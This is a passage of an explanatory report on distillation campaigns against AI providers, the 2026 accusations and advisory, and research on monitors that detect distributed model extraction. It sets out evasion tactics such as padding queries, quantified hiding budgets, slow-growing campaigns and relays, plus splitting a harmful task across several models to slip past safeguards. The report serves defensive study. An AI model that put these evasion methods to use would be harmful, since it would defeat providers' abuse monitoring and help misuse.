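### The disclosures of February and September 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In September, it accused seven Chinese companies, including the original three, and published counts for five of them.

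| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
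| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | – |

The eightyfold rise in DeepSeek's count doesn't show that its activity grew that much, because Anthropic didn't say what periods the February counts covered and may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's accounts. The counts also measure traffic, not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot's traffic included questions from its own customers, to whom it secretly passed Claude's answers.

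An intermediate count for Alibaba shows how much such figures can change. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic told the US government in a June letter that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, so the two counts should not be added together. If both are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges either took place after 5 June, at an average of 2.2 million a day, or took place earlier and were missed in the June count. The September peak of nearly 3 million a day makes the first explanation plausible. The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile, because in September Anthropic described two pools of accounts and gave the size of only one, nearly 5,000.

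Traffic per account varies more than the totals suggest. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, which works out to at most about 860 exchanges a day per account, less than a quarter of the travel agency's traffic. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account. A limit low enough to catch those accounts would cut off a large share of ordinary users, so the provider has to identify the accounts as a group.

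### How accounts are linked and attributed

Investigators need to find out who operates a suspicious account and which other accounts the same operator controls. They can use shared infrastructure to find the other accounts. In a separate investigation into biological research, Anthropic found that the operator of an account with a randomly generated e-mail address logged in through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The investigators had correctly linked it to a reseller network, but treating all its activity as one person's work would have been a mistake.

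To identify who was behind the campaigns, Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. With MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

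A match with a named employee is strong evidence if the metadata are genuine, but a match with a product plan is much weaker. AI companies release models so often that many customers' traffic would fit some company's release schedule, and many honest developers also try a new model on its first day. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how much weight each clue carried.

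Shared accounts make attribution harder still. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed a whole pool to one company would include its rivals' traffic. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the companies' requests.

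The move to a second pool also shows that a ban interrupts an operator only briefly if it has replacement accounts ready, though it loses what it paid for the banned ones. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning each one as it appears. It also requires some suspicious accounts to verify their owner's identity, and bans those that don't. This makes replacements more expensive, although an operator with false documents or willing account holders may still pass the check.

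### The resellers in between

Labs often rent their access from resellers known in the market as "transfer stations". Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one the company bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such a network can spread a campaign over several clouds and hide it among unrelated customers' requests.

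Resellers operate fairly openly. SOCRadar, a security company, found them publishing their contact details alongside code on GitHub. They take payment through WeChat and Alipay and advertise on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. A customer looking for cheap access to Claude may unknowingly share accounts with a distillation campaign.

Some resellers also sell their users' conversations. Anthropic reports that SenseTime's training data included exchanges bought from vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries that logged their users' traffic. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the purpose was to collect conversations. The signs of a campaign largely disappear in these cases, because the questions come from real users and are as varied as normal use, and the copying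 happens after the provider has delivered the answer. The provider may still detect the reseller, but it can't tell from usage records what the reseller does with its logs.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They consider it likely that the Chinese government knew, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

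According to the agencies, the companies send requests through several routes, including the providers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators that obscure who is asking. If a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. Teams of developers also share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, which costs less than paying for each token.

The first of the agencies' three recommendations is to detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They suggest watching for:

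- heavy use compared with what the subscription would normally support
- new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately
- traffic on the scale of a large company

A shared subscription might show the first sign. If a plan meant for one developer is in use 24 hours a day, either several people are using it or software is running unattended. Both can be innocent, since a single engineer may leave coding agents working overnight. A start-up may also show the second sign on the day it launches a product. These signs are therefore better for choosing which accounts to investigate than which to ban.

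The agencies also recommend that model providers, clouds and aggregators share intelligence, so that they can connect activity that each sees only in part. Suppose a campaign splits 300,000 daily requests equally among a provider's API and two clouds. Each company sees 100,000 requests and has no reason to connect the accounts making them with accounts at the other two. Sharing a list of suspect payment cards and network addresses could let the companies find the overlap without exchanging prompts. But a customer whom one company wrongly flags could then lose access to all three.

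In an April memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the administration planned to share intelligence on the campaigns with US AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust rules in its June letter. Presumably it wants to be sure that competitors can share information about customers without breaking competition law.

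### Should providers alter their answers?

The most contentious recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. One reason to prefer this to a ban is that the operator may keep paying for the slightly worse answers and train its model on them. A banned operator knows it has been detected and moves to other accounts, as Alibaba did.

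Customers flagged by mistake also don't know that their answers are being altered. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to campaigns, and its detector flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 4,750 campaign accounts and 995 innocent ones, so about one in six of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to an honest customer. A customer who was refused an answer could complain or use another model, but one who received an altered answer might put a faulty formula into a spreadsheet or a faulty function into an airline's booking system, and blame their own work when it failed.

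Acting on a correct flag can also hurt people who aren't part of the campaign. Reseller networks carry other customers' requests along with the campaign's, and Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers received answers from Claude while believing they were using a Chinese model. Altering every response sent to such an account would give all of these people worse answers.

The change might also not fool the distillers. The agencies report that the campaigns use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A lab with thousands of accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the results. Ordinary customers have no reason to do this, so they are less likely than the distillers to notice the change.

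The harm from altering a model's output depends on what the provider changes. Wrong answers are the most dangerous option. Changing only the reasoning shown before a correct answer would do less harm, but it would still mislead customers who read the reasoning to check the answer. Anthropic describes a more open measure, in which Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, making the transcripts less useful for training. Honest customers also lose some detail, but they can know about it and take it into account. Several labs found ways to recover the full reasoning anyway, and Anthropic has been adding further restrictions.

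Evidence strong enough to justify secretly giving a customer bad answers is usually strong enough to justify blocking them, and a wrongly accused customer can at least object to a block. Covert changes to factual answers or code therefore seem hard to defend. Identity checks and openly limited reasoning have drawbacks, but they don't lead anyone to rely on a false answer.

### How far to trust the accusations

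Most of the public evidence comes from parties with something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits, and in a June letter it asked for penalties on organisations that use distillation. The claims may still be true, but these interests are a reason for someone else to check the records.

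Other accounts give some support. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI has its own records, but it has the same commercial interest as Anthropic. The joint advisory has the backing of three agencies, but it isn't clear how much of it is based on their own intelligence. Anthropic had been giving the authorities technical evidence since at least February, so the advisory may agree with Anthropic partly because it draws on that evidence.

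Some details in the advisory also need explaining. The NSA, CISA and FBI include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out, so it could have contributed to later versions of V3 but not to the original R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In its own report that month, Anthropic acknowledges only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. These problems are a reason for caution about which company used which model, but they don't undermine the general finding that large campaigns took place.

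The Chinese response has been limited. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who attributes the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and says that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is right that the industry uses distillation, but that doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. His connection to SenseTime is also relevant, because Anthropic accused the company three months later.

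The copying itself is better established than how much it helped. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. If that is right, a lab could learn a good deal from a smaller campaign that is harder to detect. Kratsios, however, argued that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations" and may prove unreliable.

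The agencies mainly say that the companies violated the providers' terms of use, which are contracts the providers wrote. That is a narrower complaint than words like "theft" suggest. Their list of models for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. Using stolen cards and keys is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers. A company that paid for its own account and trained a competing model on the answers might only have broken a contract, and its usage records could look much the same.

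## How much can the queries alone reveal?

Anthropic traced MiniMax's campaign through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. A more careful operator could remove those links between accounts, leaving the provider with only the text of each account's queries to compare. Researchers' early detectors for model extraction (copying a model through its API) analyzed one account at a time.

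### One account at a time

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) presented what they believed was the first general detector of model extraction. It protects image classifiers. Many attackers at the time had few real images, so they made synthetic ones by changing earlier images by a fixed amount. PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the most similar earlier one in the same class. An ordinary user's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while fixed changes produce spikes. After 100 queries, PRADA starts testing how well the distances fit the curve and flags the account if the fit is too poor.

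On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two kinds of attack within 140 queries and a third after about 5,600, with no false alarms. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, the threshold that caught every attack also raised many false alarms on series of photos like those a self-driving car takes as it approaches a sign.

PRADA looks for signs of synthetic queries, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it misses attackers who send natural images. It also works poorly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original method to text queries, and it flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of ordinary users. Juuti and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can evade PRADA by spreading the queries over enough accounts.

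### Looking for accounts that move together

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar (October 2026), examines that gap. In its scenario, an operator controls some of the accounts active in a week, and each sends about as many queries as a typical user. The provider doesn't know which accounts the operator controls or how many. It has an embedding of every query and the records of earlier weeks. It wants an alarm that goes off in at most 1% of weeks without an extraction campaign, and a short list of accounts for people to review.

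Khilar tested this on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each scrambled IP address as an account. Khilar then added 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. In the simplest campaign, every query was a maths problem from a public dataset.

The monitor first gives each account a fingerprint of its topics, using hundreds of mathematical probes. Each probe turns a query into an arrow of length one, whose direction depends on the query's meaning, and adds up the account's arrows:

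fingerprint = e^(−iω·x₁) + e^(−iω·x₂) + … + e^(−iω·xₙ)

The x's are the embeddings of the account's n queries, ω is the probe, and each term is one arrow. If an account's 33 queries have nearly the same meaning, the arrows point in almost the same direction and their sum has a length of almost 33. If the queries are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel and their sum has a length of only about √33, or roughly 6.

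Some topics are popular with everyone, so the monitor subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of queries from the previous four weeks would give on average, then rescales the difference. The result shows how far the account departs from normal, and in which direction.

Next, the monitor compares every pair of accounts in a matrix:

C = YYᵀ/r

Each row of Y is one account's adjusted fingerprint, and r is the number of values in it. Two accounts have a high entry in C if they depart from normal in the same direction. The monitor then calculates C's leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight based on its part in the strongest shared pattern. The suspects are the smallest group of accounts that carries half the total weight.

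The diagonal of this matrix compares each account with itself, so one student who asks only about chemistry can outweigh a whole campaign. An operator can also shrink each account's departure by mixing in ordinary questions, which is called padding. Khilar reduces both problems with a step called hollowing, which deletes the diagonal, scales every fingerprint to the same length and removes the drift that all accounts share that week.

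For example, suppose two accounts both depart from normal by (4, 3). Their entry in C is proportional to 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25. If half their queries are padding, the departures shrink to about (2, 1.5) and this sum falls to about 6.25. But the departures still point in the same direction, so if each is scaled to length one, the entry is still 1, apart from random noise.

Finally, the monitor scores the suspect group:

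score = log(concentration on a broad topic) − log(concentration of near-copies)

Colleagues who paste the same template send near-copies, which lowers their score. Accounts working through a large set of varied maths problems score high.

### Setting the threshold from whole weeks

To allow for harmless groups, such as a class with the same homework, the monitor calculates the score for whole past weeks and sets the alarm at a level that only 1% of those scores exceed.

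Shuffling queries among accounts to create artificial "normal" weeks sets the threshold too low, because it breaks up the homework class and makes normal weeks look less coordinated than they are. Thresholds also go out of date. When Khilar set them once on early weeks, 12% of later weeks without a campaign exceeded them, instead of 1%.

Khilar's central point is that any monitor of this kind can reveal a campaign only if no group of ordinary users looks as unusual. For example, a set of maths questions might stand out in August but not just before school exams.

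### When no test can work

Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks, some harmless group sends queries that are statistically identical to the campaign's. A week with the campaign then looks just like one of those weeks, so any test has the same chance of going off in both. This chance is the test's power, or its recall counted by week. The false alarms in those weeks are only part of all false alarms, whose rate is α, so:

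α ≥ π × power

power ≤ α/π

With α = 1% and π = 10%, 1,000 ordinary weeks can have at most 10 false alarms, and 100 of those weeks contain the harmless group. Even if all 10 fall in those 100 weeks, the test goes off in only 10% of them, so it catches the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. To catch it in half of weeks, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 5% of ordinary weeks. A better embedding or classifier can't change this, because it would be analysing the same queries.

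If such groups appear in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula rules nothing out. A provider therefore needs to know how coordinated its own users are, which changes over time. Khilar found that the strongest shared pattern in real weeks of WildChat was 1.14 times as strong as the strongest in shuffled weeks in one period, and 2.22 times as strong in the next.

A campaign that resembles ordinary users without matching them exactly can still give itself away over several weeks. The best possible test needs, on average, about:

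weeks = ln(1/α)/D

D measures how much the scores in campaign weeks differ from those in ordinary weeks. With α = 1%, the test takes about five weeks when D is 1. If the operator imitates ordinary usage more closely and D falls to 0.1, the test takes 46 weeks, and the operator may have finished the campaign by then.

### How many useful questions can hide?

A campaign is hardest to detect when it copies real users' questions and slightly increases the share that are useful for training. In WildChat, 1.48% of queries are about the kind of maths the operator wants. At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, the campaign sends 19,680 queries, and about 291 of them would be useful even if it copied ordinary users exactly.

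Suppose the operator adds m more useful questions in place of others. If p is the ordinary share and n the number of queries, the evidence available to an ideal monitor is approximately:

m²/(2p(1 − p)n)

The operator stays hidden while this is below ln(1/α), which gives:

m = √(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α)) = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

The operator therefore gets about 342 useful answers from 19,680 queries. Statisticians call this a square-root law because quadrupling the number of queries only doubles the number of extra useful ones. The calculation assumes the monitor already knows which accounts to watch. Real monitors don't, so a real operator could hide more useful queries.

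### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar developed the monitor by repeatedly testing it on the same 24 weeks, which tends to make results look too good. Khilar therefore stopped changing the design and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to the start of September 2024. The table shows the main results for three ways of choosing the suspect group.

| How the monitor chooses suspects | False alarms | Maths questions only | Half padding | Hardest to detect |
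|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 1.8% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollowed matrix | 1.9% | 100% | 57% | 4% |
| Best of up to 20 groups from the hollowed matrix | 1.9% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

In tests with other random draws, another embedding model and larger groups of users, the three methods caught 86–100% of the simple campaigns, and the hollowed matrix caught 50–96% of the padded ones. Considering up to 20 groups did worse on padded campaigns because it gives harmless groups more chances to score high, which raises the threshold.

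The false-alarm rate was almost twice the 1% target, but the false alarms fell in only two or three of the 17 weeks, so the true rate could be quite different. To the study's credit, Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all the outcomes, including the 74 that failed.

Hiding also makes a campaign less useful to its operator. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs of the kind each campaign would collect. The simple campaign's pairs raised the model's score on a school maths test by 10.4 percentage points, the padded campaign's by 7.6 and those of the hardest campaign to detect by 2.2. Among undetected campaigns, the most effective raised the score by 4.4 points, using problems that a language model had rewritten in the style of real users.

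These differences are small, since 4.4 points is about 18 of the 400 test problems. A somewhat larger student model that already had most of the skill gained 9.8 points from only 100 questions, and hiding them with padding made no measurable difference. A lab that wants to refine a capable model may therefore lose little by hiding its questions.

### Where the monitor fails

In these tests, the operator controlled 14–50% of the accounts being compared. On a service with 100,000 accounts, an operator with 50 accounts would control 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector had both an acceptable false-alarm rate and a useful chance of catching the campaign.

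Part of the difficulty is finding the right accounts. In one experiment, as the share controlled by the operator fell from 20% to 0.5%, the original matrix went from catching every campaign to catching none. Yet when Khilar gave the scoring program the campaign's true accounts, they still scored above the threshold every time. Khilar found most of these campaigns by considering up to 20 groups, but only with thresholds chosen using the test data. The best threshold a provider could actually set gave 5% false alarms.

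The monitor also can't distinguish copying from a harmless evaluation, because it detects a group's shift to an unusual topic, whatever the reason. Companies often run standard sets of questions to compare models before choosing one. When Khilar simulated a team running a school maths test from ten accounts, the hollowed matrix flagged the team every week, as often as it flagged the simple campaign. When the team used three accounts, it was flagged in 34% of weeks.

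Relays, like the one through which Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, may be impossible to detect from queries alone. The questions come from real people, and if an account's traffic matches that of ordinary users, the α/π limit applies. An account that mixes many people's conversations might still jump between subjects more than one person would, but Khilar did not simulate relays, so whether they can be detected this way remains an open question.

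A campaign can also grow slowly enough to become part of the monitor's baseline. When campaigns grew gradually over eight weeks, the hollowed matrix caught 32% of them, down from 98%. Khilar recommends keeping an older, fixed set of reference weeks alongside the recent ones, but found in an earlier test that this restored only part of the lost detection.

All these results come from consumer chats, not API traffic. Many people can share one IP address, and one person who changes networks can appear under several. API customers also send many automated requests built from templates, as the travel agency does. Harmless groups may therefore stand out more in API traffic, which would make campaigns harder to spot.

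### Why an earlier paper was more optimistic

In June 2026, four months before Khilar's paper, Liu and colleagues reported much better results with a simpler test. It takes a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and asks whether the whole window differs from past normal queries. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

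If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, the researchers compared batches of normal queries with each other and chose the value that 95% of the results fell below.

| | Liu and colleagues | Khilar |
|---|---|---|
| What the test judges | A window of queries | Groups of accounts in one week |
| Normal traffic | Mostly benchmark text, split at random | Real chats from later weeks |
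| Campaign's share | 5–100% of queries | 14–50% of accounts in the main tests |
| False alarms | 0.3% | Up to 1.9% with the hollowed matrix |
| Caught | 59.0% at a 5% share, 93.7% at 10% | 100% of simple and 50–96% of padded campaigns with the hollowed matrix |
| What an alarm identifies | A suspicious window | A list of suspect accounts |

The results differ mainly because of what was used as normal traffic. Liu and colleagues used collections such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, plus some medical questions from WildChat. They put a random 80% of each collection in the reference set and tested for false alarms on the other 20%. Two random parts of the same collection are similar by construction, with no new trends or exam weeks to make them differ. When Khilar ran the MMD test on real weeks, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%, and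 the test caught 60% of the simple maths campaigns.

Many of the attack queries also came from a different source than the normal ones. For example, the attack queries might be Wikipedia text and the normal ones film reviews. The test could therefore flag an attack by detecting the change of source rather than anything specific to copying. In one of the hardest pairings, Liu and colleagues compared Wikipedia-based attack queries with normal questions about Wikipedia passages. The test then caught only 4% of windows in which attack queries made up 5% of the total, and 61% of windows in which they made up 10%.

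Averaging also helps explain the low false-alarm rate. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%, about what their threshold should give. When they averaged over 20 batches, it fell to 0.3%, probably mostly because the averaged scores vary less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. This is a legitimate way to make a test stricter, but it doesn't protect against changes in what users ask.

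On a large service, a random window of queries may contain none from the campaign. If the campaign makes up 0.05% of the traffic, a window of 1,500 queries contains fewer than one of its queries on average. The provider would have to group the right accounts before running the test, which is the step that failed in Khilar's larger populations.

Liu and colleagues warn that normal traffic can drift and that attack queries can contaminate the reference. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference, their test flagged 62.7% of clean windows because they differed from it. The test caught only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because they matched it. These results are good evidence that a simple test can separate different collections of text, but Khilar's weekly results are a better guide to how a monitor would behave on a live service.

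### What timing can add

Queries are more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts once some are known than for finding the first one. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the hollowed matrix identified 96–100% of the full set. However, Khilar used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

A follow-up paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), adds the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one becomes idle, another soon starts. With 40 unrelated users, the number of busy accounts would vary much more. If each program is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, the variance in the number of busy accounts is about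 a fifth of what independent users would produce.

Khilar planted such groups among up to 3,069 real accounts on a public AI service. Given 20% of a group's accounts, Khilar used 20 minutes of timing data to rank the rest above unrelated accounts, with an AUC of 0.94–1.00 across four kinds of account-sharing software. Content alarms could supply the starting accounts. According to Anthropic's October 2026 figures, which Khilar cites, the company's classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Without known accounts, the search failed in all three hours tested to find a planted group that used its accounts in a fixed order.

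Timing has the same limit as content. If each program in a campaign uses only its own account, no timing test can separate the campaign from honest customers running automated jobs. A company that spreads its work over several accounts also looks like a campaign. In the real traffic, Khilar found 46 accounts that had each completed 183–191 requests in an hour, and those counts are far too similar to be chance. The data does not show who ran the accounts or whether they broke any rule.

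A provider can learn more by slowing down a suspect group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's earlier simulations, this experiment caught every campaign that moved its work, provided some of the campaign's accounts were outside the suspect group. But it also flagged an honest team with automatic backup accounts in 82–98% of runs.

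*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require detection. Models choose their words partly at random, so 50 accounts that ask similar questions normally get 50 independent answers. The method links these choices across accounts so that the answers are no longer independent, and a copier learns less by combining them. Each account still gets answers of normal quality, which avoids the risk to honest customers that comes with altering answers. By design, the method does nothing against a campaign that uses a single account, but that account's volume would be much harder to hide.

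## What abuse lies outside the provider's view?

Khilar's monitor had an advantage because a single company handled all the campaign's queries and knew which account sent each one. In many cases of abuse, nobody is in that position. Thousands of people may share one API key, a cloud company may handle the calls instead of the model's developer, or an attacker may divide the work among several companies' models. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private server, there is no provider at all.

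### Many people behind one key

The travel agency's 4,000 daily calls all carry the same key. Suppose they come from about 2,000 travellers, and that 40 of the calls come from a fraudster who uses the assistant to draft fake hotel messages. The fraudster makes 20 times as many calls as a typical traveller but accounts for only 1% of the key's traffic. A classifier may still flag some of the messages, but the provider can't tell whether they came from one person or several, and it can block only the agency.

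If the agency sends an identifier for each end user, the provider can block the fraudster alone. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI does this after human review and warnings. If a request sent through the reseller OpenRouter has no end-user identifier, OpenRouter passes it on under one identity for the whole account, so a provider that blocks one abusive end user may also block everyone else on the account.

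An identifier is useful only if it stays the same for the same person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, but each new session brings a new ID, so a returning visitor looks like a new one. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a customer that uses one API for text and another for images has to send the same identifier to both. If the fraudster also uses a bank's assistant, the bank will probably send a different identifier, unless both companies hash the same e-mail address in the same way.

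The provider also depends on the customer to make its blocks work. OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account normally comes with a new code. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code, so the agency could help a wrongly blocked traveller only by issuing a new one. The same step would just as easily let a correctly blocked traveller back in.

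Azure's abuse monitoring assesses the customer's whole resource (its installation of the service) rather than individual users. Microsoft offers a separate feature that ranks potentially abusive users for the customer, but it works only if the customer fills in an optional "user" field.

### Models sold through another company's cloud

When a cloud company sells access to a model, either the cloud company or the model's developer may screen usage for abuse. The table shows the arrangements in the companies' 2026 documentation.

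| Cloud and model | Who screens the calls | What reaches the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: OpenAI's proprietary models | AWS, automatically | No prompts or responses |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS, automatically, with possible staff review of flagged traffic | No prompts or responses |
| Azure: OpenAI's models | Microsoft, automatically, with staff review where necessary | No prompts or responses |
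| Azure: Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic operates the model, and its staff may review flagged content |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos | Google, automatically, with possible staff review of flagged prompts | The documents disagree |

How much Bedrock traffic AWS can examine depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for a limited time, but only flagged traffic for OpenAI's proprietary models. Some large customers are temporarily exempt from this retention for Fable. AWS keeps no prompts or responses for Claude Opus 4.8, so it can't compare a suspicious prompt with earlier ones.

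On Azure, who reviews suspected abuse depends on the model's developer. When Microsoft detects signs of abuse involving OpenAI's models, it samples the customer's prompts and responses. An AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft's staff review it if necessary. Approved customers can opt out of the storage and human review, though automated review may continue. For Claude, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that flagged content can go to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team even when the model runs on Azure's machines.

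The position on Google's cloud is less clear. In August 2026, Google Cloud said that customers had to share their Fable 5 prompts and responses with Anthropic. Anthropic's more recent *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems read the data where Google stores it, but neither document describes this. For less capable models from other developers, Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default.

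These divisions matter when a developer bans someone. Suppose Anthropic bans a fraudster from its own API, and the fraudster opens an AWS account and uses Claude there. AWS can suspend the new account, but it has to recognise the fraud from its own records, without the conversations that led to the first ban. Anthropic can't use the new conversations to improve its detectors. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS might give developers anonymised classifier metrics. Anthropic could learn from such figures that abuse was rising, but not who was responsible.

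The arrangements can also change quickly. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to turn on data sharing with Anthropic to use it (InfoQ, 2026). AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and says it shares no content with developers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes another arrangement, in which eligible customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts and Anthropic's automated systems check it for patterns of misuse. The systems send flags to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review them. This works well if someone steals a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works badly if the people who receive the flags are the ones misusing the model.

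### Work divided among several models

An attacker can also use more than one company's model for the same task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests attacks that split a task and give each part to the model best suited to it. Difficult but harmless parts go to a capable model with good safeguards, and easy but malicious parts go to a weaker model without such safeguards.

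For example, the fraudster could ask the capable model for software that sends thousands of personalised e-mails, and have the weaker one write the deceptive text. The capable model's provider would see an ordinary programming request, which a classifier could correctly judge harmless. Jones and colleagues used combinations of models to produce vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, and succeeded much more often than with either model alone. They conclude that safety tests should cover combinations, because even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to misuse without producing a malicious answer.

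That early result came from older models, but the later biology and hacking experiments by Brown and colleagues support it. In both, a weak model did far better once it could pass parts of the task to a more capable one.

In those experiments, all the requests to the capable model went to one provider, which could in principle have linked them. If the requests were split among several providers, each would see only some of them. In the earlier Magnet example, the fraudster obtained three of the four components of a phishing attack, which was enough to trigger a flag. If each component had come from a different company, each company's monitor would have counted only one of the four.

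Some operations already use several companies' models. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who had Claude write fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Claude doesn't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models. Using a second model for that reason isn't evidence of an attempt to evade monitoring, but a provider that received only the image prompts would not have seen the instructions to write fake news.

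### Private and exposed servers

The weaker model in such a combination may not have a provider, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If a fraudster runs a downloaded model, its developer has no record of the calls and no account to ban.

If an honest owner of such a model sets up the server to accept requests from the internet without a password or key, anyone who finds the server's address can use the model. The attacks on Cohen and Fogel's decoy, which imitated a server like this, show that people look for such servers, but they don't show how many real servers those people use.

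Such a theft is harder to notice than a stolen API key because the victim may not be billed per token. Suppose the travel agency rents a server at a fixed hourly price and its model generates 50 tokens a second. A stranger who uses it for eight hours each night gets 1.44 million tokens a night (50 × 3,600 × 8), and the agency pays the same as if the machine had sat idle. A budget alert would fire only if the extra work caused the agency to rent more machines.

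The evidence is in the server's records. Heavy processor use at 3 am is suspicious if the agency runs no overnight jobs, and so are requests from unfamiliar addresses. Nobody else is likely to warn the agency, so it has to keep and check these records itself. It could stop most strangers from using the server by requiring a key and accepting requests only from its own network.

### The same words for a test and a break-in

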